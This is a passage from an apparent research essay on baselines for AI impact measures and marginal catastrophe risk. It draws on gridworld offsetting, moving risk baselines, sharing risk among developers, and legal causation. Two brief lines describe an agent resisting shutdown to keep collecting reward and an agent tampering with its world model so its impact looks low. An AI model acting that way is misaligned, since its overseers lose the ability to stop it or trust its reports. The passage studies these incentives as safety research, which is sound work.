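- starting state: s′ₜ = s₀, the state when the agent began;
- inaction: s′ₜ = sₜ⁽⁰⁾, the present state if the agent had done nothing since the start;
- stepwise inaction: s′ₜ = sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, the present state if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action.

For example, a robot enters a room, waters a dry plant and then closes a window, while someone else eats a sandwich. Just after the robot closes the window, the starting-state baseline has a dry plant, an open window and a sandwich. The inaction baseline has a dry plant and an open window, but no sandwich. The stepwise baseline has a watered plant, an open window and no sandwich, so it differs from the actual room only in the window.

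Krakovna and her co-authors also had to choose d. Their own measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) · Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

S is the set of all states, and R(x; s) is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. In a world of 100 states, all fully reachable from the baseline, an action that makes 30 of them unreachable scores 0.3. The researchers compared this measure with unreachability, which is how hard it is to get back to the baseline state, and with attainable utility, which is the change in how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals.

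### Interference and offsetting

The experiments used gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, set in a sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person, who eats it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt.

With the starting state as the baseline, agents penalised by relative reachability or attainable utility knocked the dish off the belt. The sushi was uneaten at the start, so a person eating it counted as a change, which the agents prevented. Krakovna and colleagues use the term interference for an agent stopping changes it did not cause. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one, these agents scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With either inaction baseline, agents scored close to 1, because the person eats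 the sushi in those baselines too.

In another gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. With the inaction baseline, many of the agents took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. The vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so this baseline penalised the agent at every step for having saved it. Undoing one's own useful effects in this way is called offsetting. It disappeared under the stepwise inaction baseline, which penalises each change only once, when the agent makes it. The starting-state baseline also worked well here, since the vase was intact at the start.

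These faults are unlikely to be due to a badly chosen penalty weight, because the researchers tried eight values of β for each combination, from 0.1 to 300, and used the one that gave the best behaviour. The way the penalty was calculated also affected behaviour. The inaction baseline did not cause offsetting when the penalty counted only irreversible losses, because the agent could always put the vase back. In a gridworld where the agent has to push a box out of its way, unreachability failed with all three baselines. It gave the maximum penalty for any irreversible move, so the agent had no reason to avoid pushing the box into a corner for good.

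A limit on catastrophe risk has a similar weakness. If a catastrophe is any event that kills at least a million people, one that kills a billion counts the same, and a developer that looks only at the probability has no reason to prefer the smaller disaster.

Stepwise inaction can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, so the comparison shows little damage. By the time the vase breaks, it is on the belt in the baseline too, so it breaks in both. Krakovna's group therefore added inaction rollouts, which simulate what would happen from the actual state and from the baseline state if the agent did nothing further. The vase breaks only in the rollout from the actual state, so the agent is penalised when it puts the vase on the belt.

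The group explained this fault with the vase example and did not run a separate experiment without rollouts. An earlier method compared the two futures at a single later moment and missed anything after it. Krakovna's group compares them at every later step but gives each step less weight than the one before. If each step has 90% of the previous step's weight, all the steps after the fiftieth together have about 0.5% of the total weight, so harm in the distant future still hardly counts.

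### When doing nothing is a poor comparison

Inaction is a good baseline only if doing nothing is safe. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an agent driving on a highway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. Krakovna's group had already noticed that the driving agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would also spill in the crash.

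A deployed AI system can create the same problem by making people dependent on it. Suppose a power company hands its grid to an AI controller and dismisses the human operators. If switching the controller off would now cause a blackout, leaving it on looks very safe by comparison. But if the company had never adopted the controller, the operators would still be running the grid. In a footnote, Lindner and colleagues distinguish an early definition of inaction, in which the agent was never deployed, from later work, in which the agent is present but idle. They note that an agent's mere presence can influence its environment.

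A designer can instead compare each action with a named alternative. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the utility of an action a as

Rₜ(a) = Yₜ(a) − β · HR(Xₜ; a, a′)

where Y is the outcome, HR is the rate of harm in situation X, and a′ is a reference action. The designer either specifies a′ in advance or takes it from a baseline policy. For the power grid, a′ could be handing control back to trained operators. But somebody still has to find a safe reference, and Lindner's group considers that an unsolved problem for tasks such as driving, which need continuous control.

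Offsetting is also sometimes desirable. In an example that Lindner and colleagues take from later work by Krakovna, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Closing the door offsets the effect of opening it, and is clearly what the agent should do. Under stepwise inaction with rollouts, the agent is penalised for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce that penalty.

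Lindner's group proposes that an agent should undo the side effects of the means it used, such as the open door, but keep the results that were the purpose of the task, such as a vase saved from the belt. None of the baselines the group examined produces both behaviours. Krakovna had suggested allowing all offsetting and rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues reply that a large enough reward could lead the agent to ignore other harm, that many tasks have no clear end, and that an agent still collecting rewards has a reason to resist being switched off.

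Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, think that short-term offsetting is often harmless or useful, but that reversing an old change can hurt people who have since made decisions that rely on it.

Despite these objections, stepwise inaction remains in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because it penalises each action only once and never penalises inaction. The newer objections concern the choice of what to measure more than the choice of baseline. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes an assistant that gradually takes influence away from a bystander. The same states stay reachable, but only because others can bring them about, so relative reachability shows no change.

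### Chaotic surroundings

In a chaotic environment, a tiny disturbance eventually changes almost everything, so a single baseline state is of little use. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a test environment of this kind based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. Some levels contain a source of random new cells, so two runs differ even without an agent.

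They therefore compared distributions by running each level with and without the agent, recording 1,000 further states from each run, and measuring how far the average patterns differed. Even so, in levels with random cells, two runs without an agent differed by roughly 10% of the average number of random cells. This sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of states, so reducing it to 1% would take about 100,000 states.

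Lindner and colleagues expect that, without a method like this, an agent in a chaotic environment would face a heavy penalty for almost everything it does. It would then do nothing, unless the designer made the penalty so light that the agent could also cause real harm.

Added catastrophe risk has the advantage that it is already a comparison of probabilities. A release will change countless details of the next ten years, including the weather, but these matter only if they change the probability of a catastrophe. Small differences in probability are still hard to detect. An assessor would need about 75,000 independent simulations of each world to tell a risk of 4.0% from one of 3.8% with reasonable confidence. SafeLife could take its 1,000 states from one long run because its patterns settle down or regrow. A world may not recover from a catastrophe, so the assessor would need separate runs.

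### From agents to developers

The three baselines for agents resemble three ways of judging a release. This is only an analogy, and the last column of the table is a guess at how the same incentive might affect a company.

| Agent's baseline | Closest baseline for a release | Fault in agents | Possible effect on a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world at a fixed date | Interference | It tries to block changes made by others |
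| Inaction since the start | Status quo trajectory | Offsetting | It uses up a safety gain by taking new risks |
| Stepwise inaction | The world just after the latest release | Missed delayed effects | It leaves out harm that appears after the next release |

If rivals' releases since 2023 count towards a developer's added risk, the developer has a reason to interfere with its rivals. This could be welcome, for example if it reports flaws in their safeguards. But the developer also has a reason to lobby against a rival's open model that adds 0.1 points of risk and does a great deal of good, because the assessment counts only the risk.

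A developer facing a risk limit can also offset, but has less incentive to. Suppose a system would lower catastrophe risk by 0.3 points relative to the status quo trajectory. Under a limit of 0.25 points, the developer could add a feature that raises risk by 0.5 points and still pass, with a net increase of 0.2 points. The agent with the vase undid its own good work because the penalty applied to improvements as well as damage. The limit doesn't penalize a developer for reducing risk, so the developer would give up the improvement only to gain something else.

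Delayed effects matter most for open models. If a developer releases a model's weights in January and someone uses them to make a dangerous version in June, an assessor who compares August with July will already have that version in the baseline. Measuring risk over ten years serves the same purpose as an inaction rollout. It solves this problem in principle, because a January forecast should include what people will do with the weights in June.

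The gridworld agents were built to maximise a score, while companies must also consider the law, their reputation and their staff's views. The experiments therefore show what incentives a baseline creates, but not how strongly a company would respond to them.

### How small increases add up

A ten-year forecast for each release doesn't stop risk from accumulating across releases. As in the earlier example, releases that each add 0.2 points all pass a 0.25-point limit measured against a moving baseline. After 25 such releases, a risk that started at 1.5% has reached 6.5%, 5 points above the fixed baseline.

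An agent with a stepwise baseline would incur a penalty of 0.2β for each of these changes, or 5β in total, the same as for a single change of 5 points. The developers, by contrast, face no penalty as long as each release stays under the limit. The accumulation therefore comes from combining a moving baseline with a limit that applies to each release separately.

Krueger points out that this combination also encourages developers to take smaller steps. A developer whose next system would add 1.0 point of risk fails the test, but it can release five intermediate versions that add 0.2 each and add the same risk in the same time. Risk also adds up across developers, so if ten companies each raise it by one point a month, the total rises by ten points a month.

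The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this accumulation in connection with open models. The first edition, published in 2025, used the same "boiling frog" image as Ziosi's group and said that companies or regulators must set a stable threshold for tolerable risk before they analyse marginal risk.

Even a definition of catastrophe can have a moving baseline. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) start from the state of the world when an agent becomes available and set the baseline at the value people can expect from then on if nobody deploys it. Their second reference point, orthogonal value, is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as one in which everything is arranged at random. The further an agent's performance falls from the baseline towards orthogonal value, the more catastrophic it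 is. A robot that breaks a vase falls only slightly below the baseline.

The definition measures how bad an outcome is, which a probability of catastrophe alone cannot do. But it deals with one agent at a time. If 25 agents in succession each undo 3% of what people have achieved, about 47% remains at the end. Each agent's baseline begins when that agent becomes available, so 25 separate assessments would each show a loss of only 3%. To measure the combined loss, an assessor would have to keep the baseline from before the first agent.

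### Developers who move their own baseline

The analogy between developers and gridworld agents fails in an important respect, because a developer can provoke its rivals and so change the baseline for its next release without incurring a penalty. A gridworld agent cannot change its starting state, and the designers compute the inaction baseline from a simulation in which the agent never acts. Under stepwise inaction, the agent's actions do become part of its later baselines, but it has already been penalised for them.

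Suppose a developer announces a new system in January, and rivals speed up their own work in response. This raises the ten-year catastrophe risk on the status quo trajectory from 3.4% to 3.8%. When the developer assesses the release in June, the risk with the system deployed is 4.0%. The added risk over the status quo trajectory is 0.2 points, so the release passes. If the baseline were instead a world in which the developer had never announced the system, the added risk would be 0.6 points and the release would fail.

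Both figures are correct. The June decision adds 0.2 points, and the whole project adds 0.6. A regulator that looks only at the June decision misses the other 0.4, so it should also ask for a comparison that begins before the announcement. The same distinction separates a baseline in which an agent is present but idle from one in which nobody ever deployed it.

A developer might also influence its baseline if it makes the forecast itself. Naiff and Goel warn that an agent that computes its own baseline has an incentive to tamper with its world model so that its impact looks low. A developer that forecasts its rivals' behaviour has a similar incentive to overestimate the danger they will pose, because a more dangerous baseline makes its own system look safer.

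Comparisons with competitors can also make safety standards collapse quickly. Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible developer sets the baseline for everyone. Suppose five developers each have 20 users a year who want help with a weapon and won't switch to another product. All five have safeguards that stop 95% of these people, so on average 5 of the 100 get help. One developer then weakens its safeguards until they stop only 20%, and the average rises to 20 people. If the other four respond by weakening theirs until they stop only 25%, it rises to 76. The first developer's decision adds 15 people directly, and the other four's response adds another 56.

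A race could start without anyone intending to break a norm. Williams and colleagues note that Meta weighs benefits as well as risks when it decides how to release models below its critical threshold, which may lead it to accept weaker safeguards. Other companies that compare their models with Meta's could then weaken their own safeguards.

### Remedies for accumulation

The table compares four rules for developers who together want to make five releases a year for five years. Each release adds 0.2 percentage points to a risk that starts at 1.5%. The last column shows the results if the developers split every release into four smaller ones.

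| Rule | Risk after five years | Risk if developers split every release into four |
|---|---|---|
| Each release adds at most 0.25 points to the current risk | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| All releases together add at most 0.5 points a year | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Total risk stays at or below 3.0% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| All releases together add at most 1.0 point to the starting risk | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The yearly limit removes most of the advantage of smaller steps. Krueger says one could set a permitted rate of increase for a developer acting alone, though he had not seen anyone propose it. A separate limit for each company would be much weaker, because ten companies allowed 0.5 points each could add 5 points in a year. Even an industry-wide limit of 0.5 points a year lets risk rise indefinitely, by 15 points over 30 years.

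A yearly limit gives society time to prepare. If better defences reduced risk by 0.5 points a year, they would cancel the permitted increase. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* suggests that resilience and stronger defences could keep marginal risk low as AI improves. But the 2026 edition finds little concrete evidence that most such measures work against dangers from AI, so a regulator shouldn't count on this reduction until someone has measured it.

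The ceiling of 3.0% is the kind of stable threshold recommended in the 2025 edition. It counts risk from every source, so a developer could fail because of something unrelated to AI. A cumulative budget of 1.0 point avoids that if it counts only the risk that AI systems add, but someone has to divide it up. If the budget goes to whoever applies first, developers will hurry to release before it runs out. If each of five companies gets its own budget of 1.0 point, total risk can again rise by 5 points.

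A regulator could also return part of the budget to a developer that repairs damage, and Lindner's distinction helps decide which repairs should count. A developer that fixes software flaws its model helped criminals find deserves the credit, like an agent that closes the door behind it. A developer that wants credit for an unrelated safety benefit, so that it can release something more dangerous, does not deserve it, because it is acting like the agent that puts the vase back on the belt. Withdrawing a closed model could earn credit too, but nobody can withdraw an open one.

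Another option is to copy the agents' penalty and charge for every point of added risk. At $1 billion a point, a release that adds 0.2 points costs $200 million, and splitting it into four doesn't reduce the total. The price is hard to set, because too high a charge stops useful releases and too low a charge permits dangerous ones. Designers of impact measures have the same difficulty setting β. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that adjusts as the system runs, with formal guarantees on the rate of violations. A regulator could adjust its price after minor incidents, but it can't wait for several catastrophes before raising a price that is too low.

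The easiest remedy is to report added risk relative to both a fixed and a moving baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* already asks developers to specify which kind they use. For the last of the 25 releases, its developer would report 0.2 points of added risk relative to the world just before that release and 5.0 points relative to the start. Publishing the 5.0 figure wouldn't stop the release, but a regulator needs it to enforce a risk budget, and the 0.2 figure shows how much risk refusing this release would avoid.

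Developers shouldn't calculate the fixed figure only by adding up earlier reports, because the errors in those reports accumulate. If 25 estimates of 0.2 points each have independent errors of about 0.1, the total of 5.0 is uncertain by about 0.5. But if every estimate is too low by 0.1, the true total is 7.5. Developers are more likely to err in the same direction if they use similar methods and all benefit from a low figure, so somebody should occasionally estimate the risk relative to the fixed baseline without relying on the earlier reports.

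## Whose risk it is when several developers could cause the same catastrophe

Anyone who sets a risk budget for the whole industry has to divide it among developers. This is fairly easy if each developer adds a separate danger, but much harder if several could cause the same catastrophe, because each can then argue that the catastrophe would probably have happened anyway.

### Three developers

Krueger first reasoned that, with three to ten developers at the frontier, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. A reply to his post gave a counterexample. Three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI system able to kill everyone. The first such system decides the outcome, because if it is aligned (safely under human direction), it will stop dangerous ones from emerging later. But there is a 90% chance that it is misaligned and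 kills everyone. The total risk is:

0.9 × (1 − 0.2³) = 89.28%

The risk is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two, and 89.28% with three. The third developer therefore adds only 2.88 percentage points, about one thirty-first of the total.

All three developers can make this calculation, each taking the other two as given. Their shares sum to 8.64 points, which leaves 80.64 points that no developer counts as its own. With ten such developers, the total risk would be about 90%, and each would add less than 0.0001 points.

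This is overdetermination, in which several causes are each sufficient for the same outcome. Krueger accepted the correction and compared it to drawing two aces when one is enough to win. He also pointed out that his original reasoning works better when the risk is small. In the earlier example of two systems that each had a 1% chance of escaping control, the second added almost half of the total risk. Measuring against the status quo trajectory therefore leaves the largest part of the risk unassigned when the technology is most dangerous.

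On the same figures, the first developer to pause would remove 2.88 points of risk, the next 14.4, and the last 72.

### Ways of sharing the risk

| Method | Comparison | Each developer's share | Sum of the three shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted last | All three developers against the other two | 2.88 points | 8.64 points |
| Counted first | One developer against none | 72.00 points | 216.00 points |
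| Shapley value | Average over every order | 29.76 points | 89.28 points |

Using the status quo trajectory as the baseline means counting a developer last. Counting it first assumes everyone else has stopped, and counting all three developers this way gives shares that add up to far more than the total risk.

The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, comes from the branch of game theory that studies how groups divide gains and costs. Imagine the three developers starting work one after another, in each of the six possible orders. Each developer comes first in two orders, second in two and last in two, so on average it adds:

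(72 + 14.4 + 2.88) / 3 = 29.76 points

These shares sum to the total risk. In this example, 29.76% is also the probability that a given developer's system will be the one that kills everyone, so it is a natural measure of that developer's share.

However, the Shapley share is a poor guide to whether a developer should take part. Suppose the third developer is more careful, so that its system has only a 50% chance of being misaligned. If all the developers that succeed are equally likely to be first, the total risk is about 76.1% with the careful developer and 86.4% without it, so its participation lowers the risk by 10.3 points. Yet its Shapley share is plus 8.3 points, because it adds 40 points in the orderings in which it is added first.

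A developer that trusts these estimates, and is sure the others will carry on, should base its decision on the 10.3-point reduction. A regulator dividing the cost of compulsory insurance could reasonably use the 8.3 points, since the careful developer's own system may still kill everyone.

The Shapley value also needs a risk estimate for every combination of developers. Three developers have 8 combinations and ten have 1,024, nearly all of which will never exist. Counting each developer last needs far fewer estimates, but companies can manipulate it. If a company splits its project between two subsidiaries that will succeed or fail together, neither adds any risk when counted last.

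### Developers that fail together

Krueger's other correction was that developers use similar technology, so their failures are correlated. The effect depends on what they have in common.

| Assumption | Total risk | Added by the last developer | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 89.28% | 2.88 points | 29.76 points |
| Either all three build such a system or none does | 72.00% | 0 points | 24.00 points |
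| One misaligned system is enough, and alignment fails independently | 97.80% | 5.64 points | 32.60 points |
| One misaligned system is enough, and alignment fails for all or none | 89.28% | 2.88 points | 29.76 points |

In the original example, only the first system matters, so it makes no difference whether the developers' alignment methods fail together. If an aligned system can't stop later ones, however, this does affect the total risk. Each developer then has a 72% chance of causing the catastrophe, and if these chances are independent, the total is 1 − 0.28³, or 97.8%. If the three methods can fail only together, through a shared flaw, the total is 89.28%.

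Correlation therefore lowers both the total risk and the amount the last developer adds. When all three succeed or fail together, the risk stays at 72% even if one developer withdraws.

Competition may have the opposite effect. If a third developer makes everyone hurry, and that raises the chance of misalignment from 90% to 92%, the total risk is 91.3%. The third developer then adds 4.9 percentage points instead of 2.9.

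### But-for causation

The same difficulty arises when people look for a cause after a catastrophe. Under the but-for test, a release caused a catastrophe only if the catastrophe would not have happened without it. Suppose developer A's system kills a million people in March, and developer B's system would have killed the same people in April. Under this test, neither developer caused the deaths, because B's system would have killed those people if A's had not, and B's system has killed nobody.

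Such cases would be common in the three-developer example. If each developer's success at alignment is independent of the others', a given developer's system has a 29.76% chance of killing everyone. People would have survived without that developer in only 5.57 of those percentage points, either because nobody else would have built such a system (2.88 points) or because the next system would have been aligned (2.69 points). So no developer passes the but-for test in about 81% of the catastrophes.

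*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a definition of causation that avoids this result. It applies the but-for test while holding some of the actual facts fixed. In one of the paper's examples, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. He would have died even without the heart attack, but it clearly killed him. The cannonball did not in fact kill him, and if we hold that fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack was the cause. Likewise, B's system did not in fact kill anyone. If we hold that fixed and remove A's system, the million people live, so A's release caused their deaths.

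If both systems act at the same moment and either alone would cause the catastrophe, there is no such fact to hold fixed. On this definition, the two releases together are the cause, and each is part of it. That seems right for an industry whose members all take the same risk, though it doesn't settle how much blame each should bear.

The guaranteed-safe AI paper, which Halpern also co-wrote, adopts this account of harm in an appendix but simplifies its definition of causation. Dalrymple and colleagues treat one event as the cause of another if a different event would have led to a different result, though they acknowledge that the actual definition is more complicated. The simplified version is the but-for test, so a verifier that used it would find that A's release in March caused no harm. A safety specification for a world with several developers needs the full definition.

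### The default is also a baseline

Beckers and his co-authors count causing a worse outcome instead of a better one as harm only if the outcome is also below the default utility, as in the guaranteed-safe AI paper. They call the harm strict if, in addition, the alternative action would not in fact have led to an even worse outcome.

The default separates harming people from failing to benefit them. A customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters normally receive one, but not in European countries where waiters don't expect tips. The causal facts are the same in both places, and only the default differs.

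For AI, the default serves as the baseline. Suppose utility runs from 0, if everyone dies, to 1, if no disaster happens, and an accident with an AI system leaves the world at 0.7. If the default is a world without disasters, the accident is harmful. If other developers' releases have already led people to expect 0.6, the same accident does no harm. A default defined as whatever is normal has the same weakness as a moving baseline, because it can fall as people get used to danger. Dalrymple's appendix calls the definition "just a starting point".

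Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage, because reasonable people disagree about defaults and the definition makes the disagreement explicit. That is useful in a debate, but a verifier can't begin until somebody has chosen a default.

Whether a harm is strict also depends on which alternatives the model includes. In another of their examples, a self-driving car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle. The manufacturer assumes that a driver needs ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence and injures Bob, its driver. Doing nothing would have injured him much more severely. If that was the only alternative, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that steering into the fence was justified. Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, because he could have steered around the vehicle. If he is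 right, adding this option to the model makes the harm strict.

A developer makes the manufacturer's argument when it justifies releasing a dangerous system by saying that a rival would have released a worse one. A critic who thinks the developer could have worked for a pause adds a third option, as Bob does.

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) measure harm by comparing an action with a default action instead of a default utility. Beckers's group objects that the default action can then never be harmful. If the default is to follow the medical guidelines, a doctor who follows them counts as doing no harm, even if the patient has a terrible allergic reaction. Richens and his co-authors would compare the treatment with no treatment instead. A regulator could make the same mistake with AI by choosing "release with the industry's usual safeguards" as the default action.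 Any developer that did this would count as doing no harm, whatever happened next.

Richens and colleagues also distinguish direct harm from total harm. In one case, a thief takes one dollar from a man and so prevents a more effective thief from taking two. In another, a woman shoots a captive to spare him from being tortured to death. The two cases have the same causal structure, but most people would blame the thief more readily than the woman. Measuring direct harm means holding the other person's conduct fixed, so the stolen dollar counts in full. Total harm includes what the other person would have done, so the shot counts as harmless compared with not shooting.

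The researchers use total harm for the shooting because the woman fired to prevent the torture. By the same reasoning, a developer that wants credit for forestalling a more dangerous rival should have to show that this was its reason for releasing its system, not a side effect of competing for customers.

### The asbestos cases

English courts faced a version of this problem with mesothelioma, a cancer caused mainly by asbestos. Several employers had negligently exposed the same workers to asbestos, and doctors could not tell whose fibres had started the disease. If two employers were equally likely to be responsible, a worker could not show that either one had more likely than not caused the cancer, so neither would have been liable under the ordinary but-for test.

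In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords considered workers who developed mesothelioma after more than one employer had exposed them to asbestos. The workers could not prove which employer's asbestos had caused the disease, but the Lords allowed them to claim from an employer that had materially increased their risk. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. Parliament reversed that decision for mesothelioma within months. Under the Compensation Act 2006, a worker can recover full damages from any one of the responsible employers, which can then claim contributions from the others.

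*Barker* resembles the Shapley value in that the shares sum to the whole loss. But under *Barker* the worker loses a bankrupt employer's share, whereas the 2006 Act makes the remaining employers pay it. A similar law for AI would make each developer in the example liable for the full 89.28 points, which would give all three a strong reason to monitor one another.

*Fairchild* offers little support for making developer B pay, because the employers had all exposed the worker, whereas B had released nothing by March. Courts act after the harm, when a company may be unable to compensate a million families. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue. A regulator would therefore have to charge developers in advance, through fees or compulsory insurance, using estimated shares instead of evidence about an actual disaster.

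### Net and gross harm

A system's added risk is the risk of catastrophe it causes minus the risk it averts. In the three-developer example with independent alignment, the third developer causes 5.57 points of catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. It also averts 2.69 points by building an aligned system before someone else builds a misaligned one. Its added risk is the difference, 2.88 points.

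Usually, an assessor has only the two overall probabilities. Suppose catastrophe risk is 2.0% with an invented system and 1.5% without it. Each possible future in which a catastrophe happens in at least one of the two worlds belongs to one of three groups, with these probabilities in percentage points:

- *a*: it happens only with the system, which therefore causes it;
- *b*: it happens only without the system, which therefore averts it;
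- *c*: it happens either way.

The risk is a + c = 2.0% with the system and b + c = 1.5% without it, so the added risk is a − b = 0.5 percentage points. The overlap c must lie between 0% and 1.5%. The probability that the system causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened is a = 2.0% − c, which lies between 0.5% and 2.0%. The probability that it averts one is b = 1.5% − c, which lies between 0% and 1.5%.

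The added risk is 0.5 points at both ends of the range. At the lower end, the system averts nothing and adds 0.5 points of risk from new catastrophes. At the upper end, it averts every catastrophe that would have happened without it and causes an entirely different set.

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) derives sharp bounds of this kind, meaning that the available probabilities can't narrow them further. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) works through a medical example in which 49% of patients recover with a treatment and 21% without it. Those rates are consistent with the treatment harming nobody or harming up to 21% of patients, who would have recovered without it. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) gives formulas for any number of treatments and outcomes, which could let an assessor treat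 catastrophes of different sizes separately, and mentions legal attribution as one application.

More detailed information can narrow the range. Suppose there is an even chance that governments will be hostile to one another over the period. If they are, the system raises the risk from 1.0% to 3.0%, and if they aren't, it lowers the risk from 2.0% to 1.0%. The average risk is still 1.5% without the system and 2.0% with it. But the system must cause at least 2.0 points of new catastrophes in the hostile case, so it causes at least 1.0 point on average, twice the earlier minimum. The maximum is still 2.0 points. The minimum rises here only because the system raises risk in one case and lowers it in the other.

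For rare events, the upper bound on gross harm is the absolute risk with the system deployed, 2.0% in this example. This matters for specifications that give no credit for disasters prevented, like the one in ARIA's 2024 thesis. If a verifier can estimate both probabilities from its world model but has no information about the overlap, it can guarantee a limit on gross harm only by keeping the absolute risk below that limit, and the baseline doesn't help.

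### Whether averted harm should cancel caused harm

Richens and colleagues argue that it should not always do so. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients recover, but half of the people the second treatment kills would have survived without it, so it harms 10% of patients. Doctors would prefer the first treatment, which harms nobody.

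*What's the Harm?* (2022) similarly argues that a change with no average effect can't be called harmless, because it may hurt a large group while helping another.

To capture the doctors' preference, Richens and his co-authors subtract a penalty for harm from the ordinary utility:

V = U − λh

Here U is the utility of the outcome, h is the harm relative to the default action, and λ measures aversion to causing harm. Suppose an AI system would cause 1.0 point of catastrophe risk and avert 1.5 points, lowering the total risk by 0.5. If λ is 1, catastrophes the system causes count double, so the harm of 2.0 points exceeds the benefit of 1.5 and the system should not be deployed. The system should be deployed if λ is below 0.5.

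A consequentialist would reply that refusing this system leaves catastrophe risk half a point higher. Dawid and Senn make the corresponding argument about medicine. Giving each patient the treatment with the best chance of recovery produces the most recoveries, so they find it hard to see how a rule that produces fewer could be ethical. They could still accept the doctors' preference between the two treatments above, because it causes no extra deaths.

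Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, trace the disagreement to the distinction between causing a death and failing to prevent one. They add that medical practice often judges treatments by average results. A doctor may meet the standard of care by prescribing a new drug that trials have found to be as good as the old one, even if some patients would have done better on the old drug. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), they argue that both notions of harm lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings.

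The consequentialist reply is strongest for a catastrophe that would kill everyone, because the people the system might kill are then the same people it might save, and giving extra weight to the deaths it causes makes all of them more likely to die. The reply is weaker when the two groups differ. A system might avert pandemics in countries that can afford the vaccines it helps design, while giving attackers new weapons to use against poorer countries. People in the poorer countries could reasonably object to a calculation that offsets their deaths with lives saved elsewhere.

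Even a strict consequentialist should want to know the gross figures, because they can help a developer find a better design. If a developer knows that its system causes 1.0 point of catastrophe risk and averts 1.5, it can look for a version that causes 0.2 and still averts 1.4. That version would lower the total risk by 1.2 points instead of 0.5. Large reductions in harm sometimes require only a small loss of benefit. When Richens and colleagues applied their method to a model of the drug aripiprazole, they found that a lower dose could cut the harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the benefit.

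## Bounding risk in a world that nobody observes

Sharing risk among developers, or weighing averted harm against caused harm, requires the probability of catastrophe both with the system and in the baseline. In guaranteed-safe AI, the verifier has to derive both probabilities from a world model. After a release, people can check the world model against what happens with the system in place, but they can't observe the baseline.

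### Running the model twice

To bound added risk, the verifier runs the same world model under two interventions. In one run the developer deploys the system, and in the other the baseline applies. For a world model m, the added risk is

Δ(m) = Pₘ(catastrophe by time T | do(deploy)) − Pₘ(catastrophe by time T | do(baseline))

and the verifier has to prove that this difference stays below a limit.

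"Do" marks an intervention. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) describes an intervention as fixing a variable at a chosen value and cutting its dependence on whatever normally determines it. Comparing past years with and without releases would not reliably show the effect of such an intervention. If developers tend to withhold systems when the world is already tense, years with releases will look safer than years without them, even if the releases did nothing to reduce risk.

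Each of the four baselines is a different intervention on the same model. For the status quo trajectory, the assessor changes one developer's decision and lets everything else proceed. A coordinated pause requires changing every developer's decision, and the no-deployment baseline requires holding the world's technology fixed for ten years. There is less evidence about what would follow from interventions that change more.

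Dalrymple and colleagues' formal specification needs a small adjustment because it scores one policy at a time, from 0 to 1, while added risk compares two policies and can be negative. An assessor can write the baseline policy into the specification and count negative values as zero. The paper's specifications can express this comparison because they may include counterfactual queries and hyperproperties, which are properties of several runs considered together.

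### Forecasts and hindsight

After a catastrophe, an inquiry would ask whether it would have happened anyway, which is harder to answer than the verifier's forecasting question. In the earlier example of unknown overlap, the risk was 2.0% with the system and 1.5% without it. If a catastrophe happens with the system, the chance that it would also have happened without it could be anything from 0% to 75% (1.5 divided by 2.0).

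To answer such a question, an analyst first uses what happened to update beliefs about hidden causes, such as chance events, then reruns the model with the same hidden causes and a different decision. Lally and her co-authors note that many causal models can fit the same data and still give different results for the rerun. In their example, a learned model of sepsis treatment suggests that a different dose at one step would have saved a patient, while other models that fit the data suggest that the patient would have deteriorated whatever the dose.

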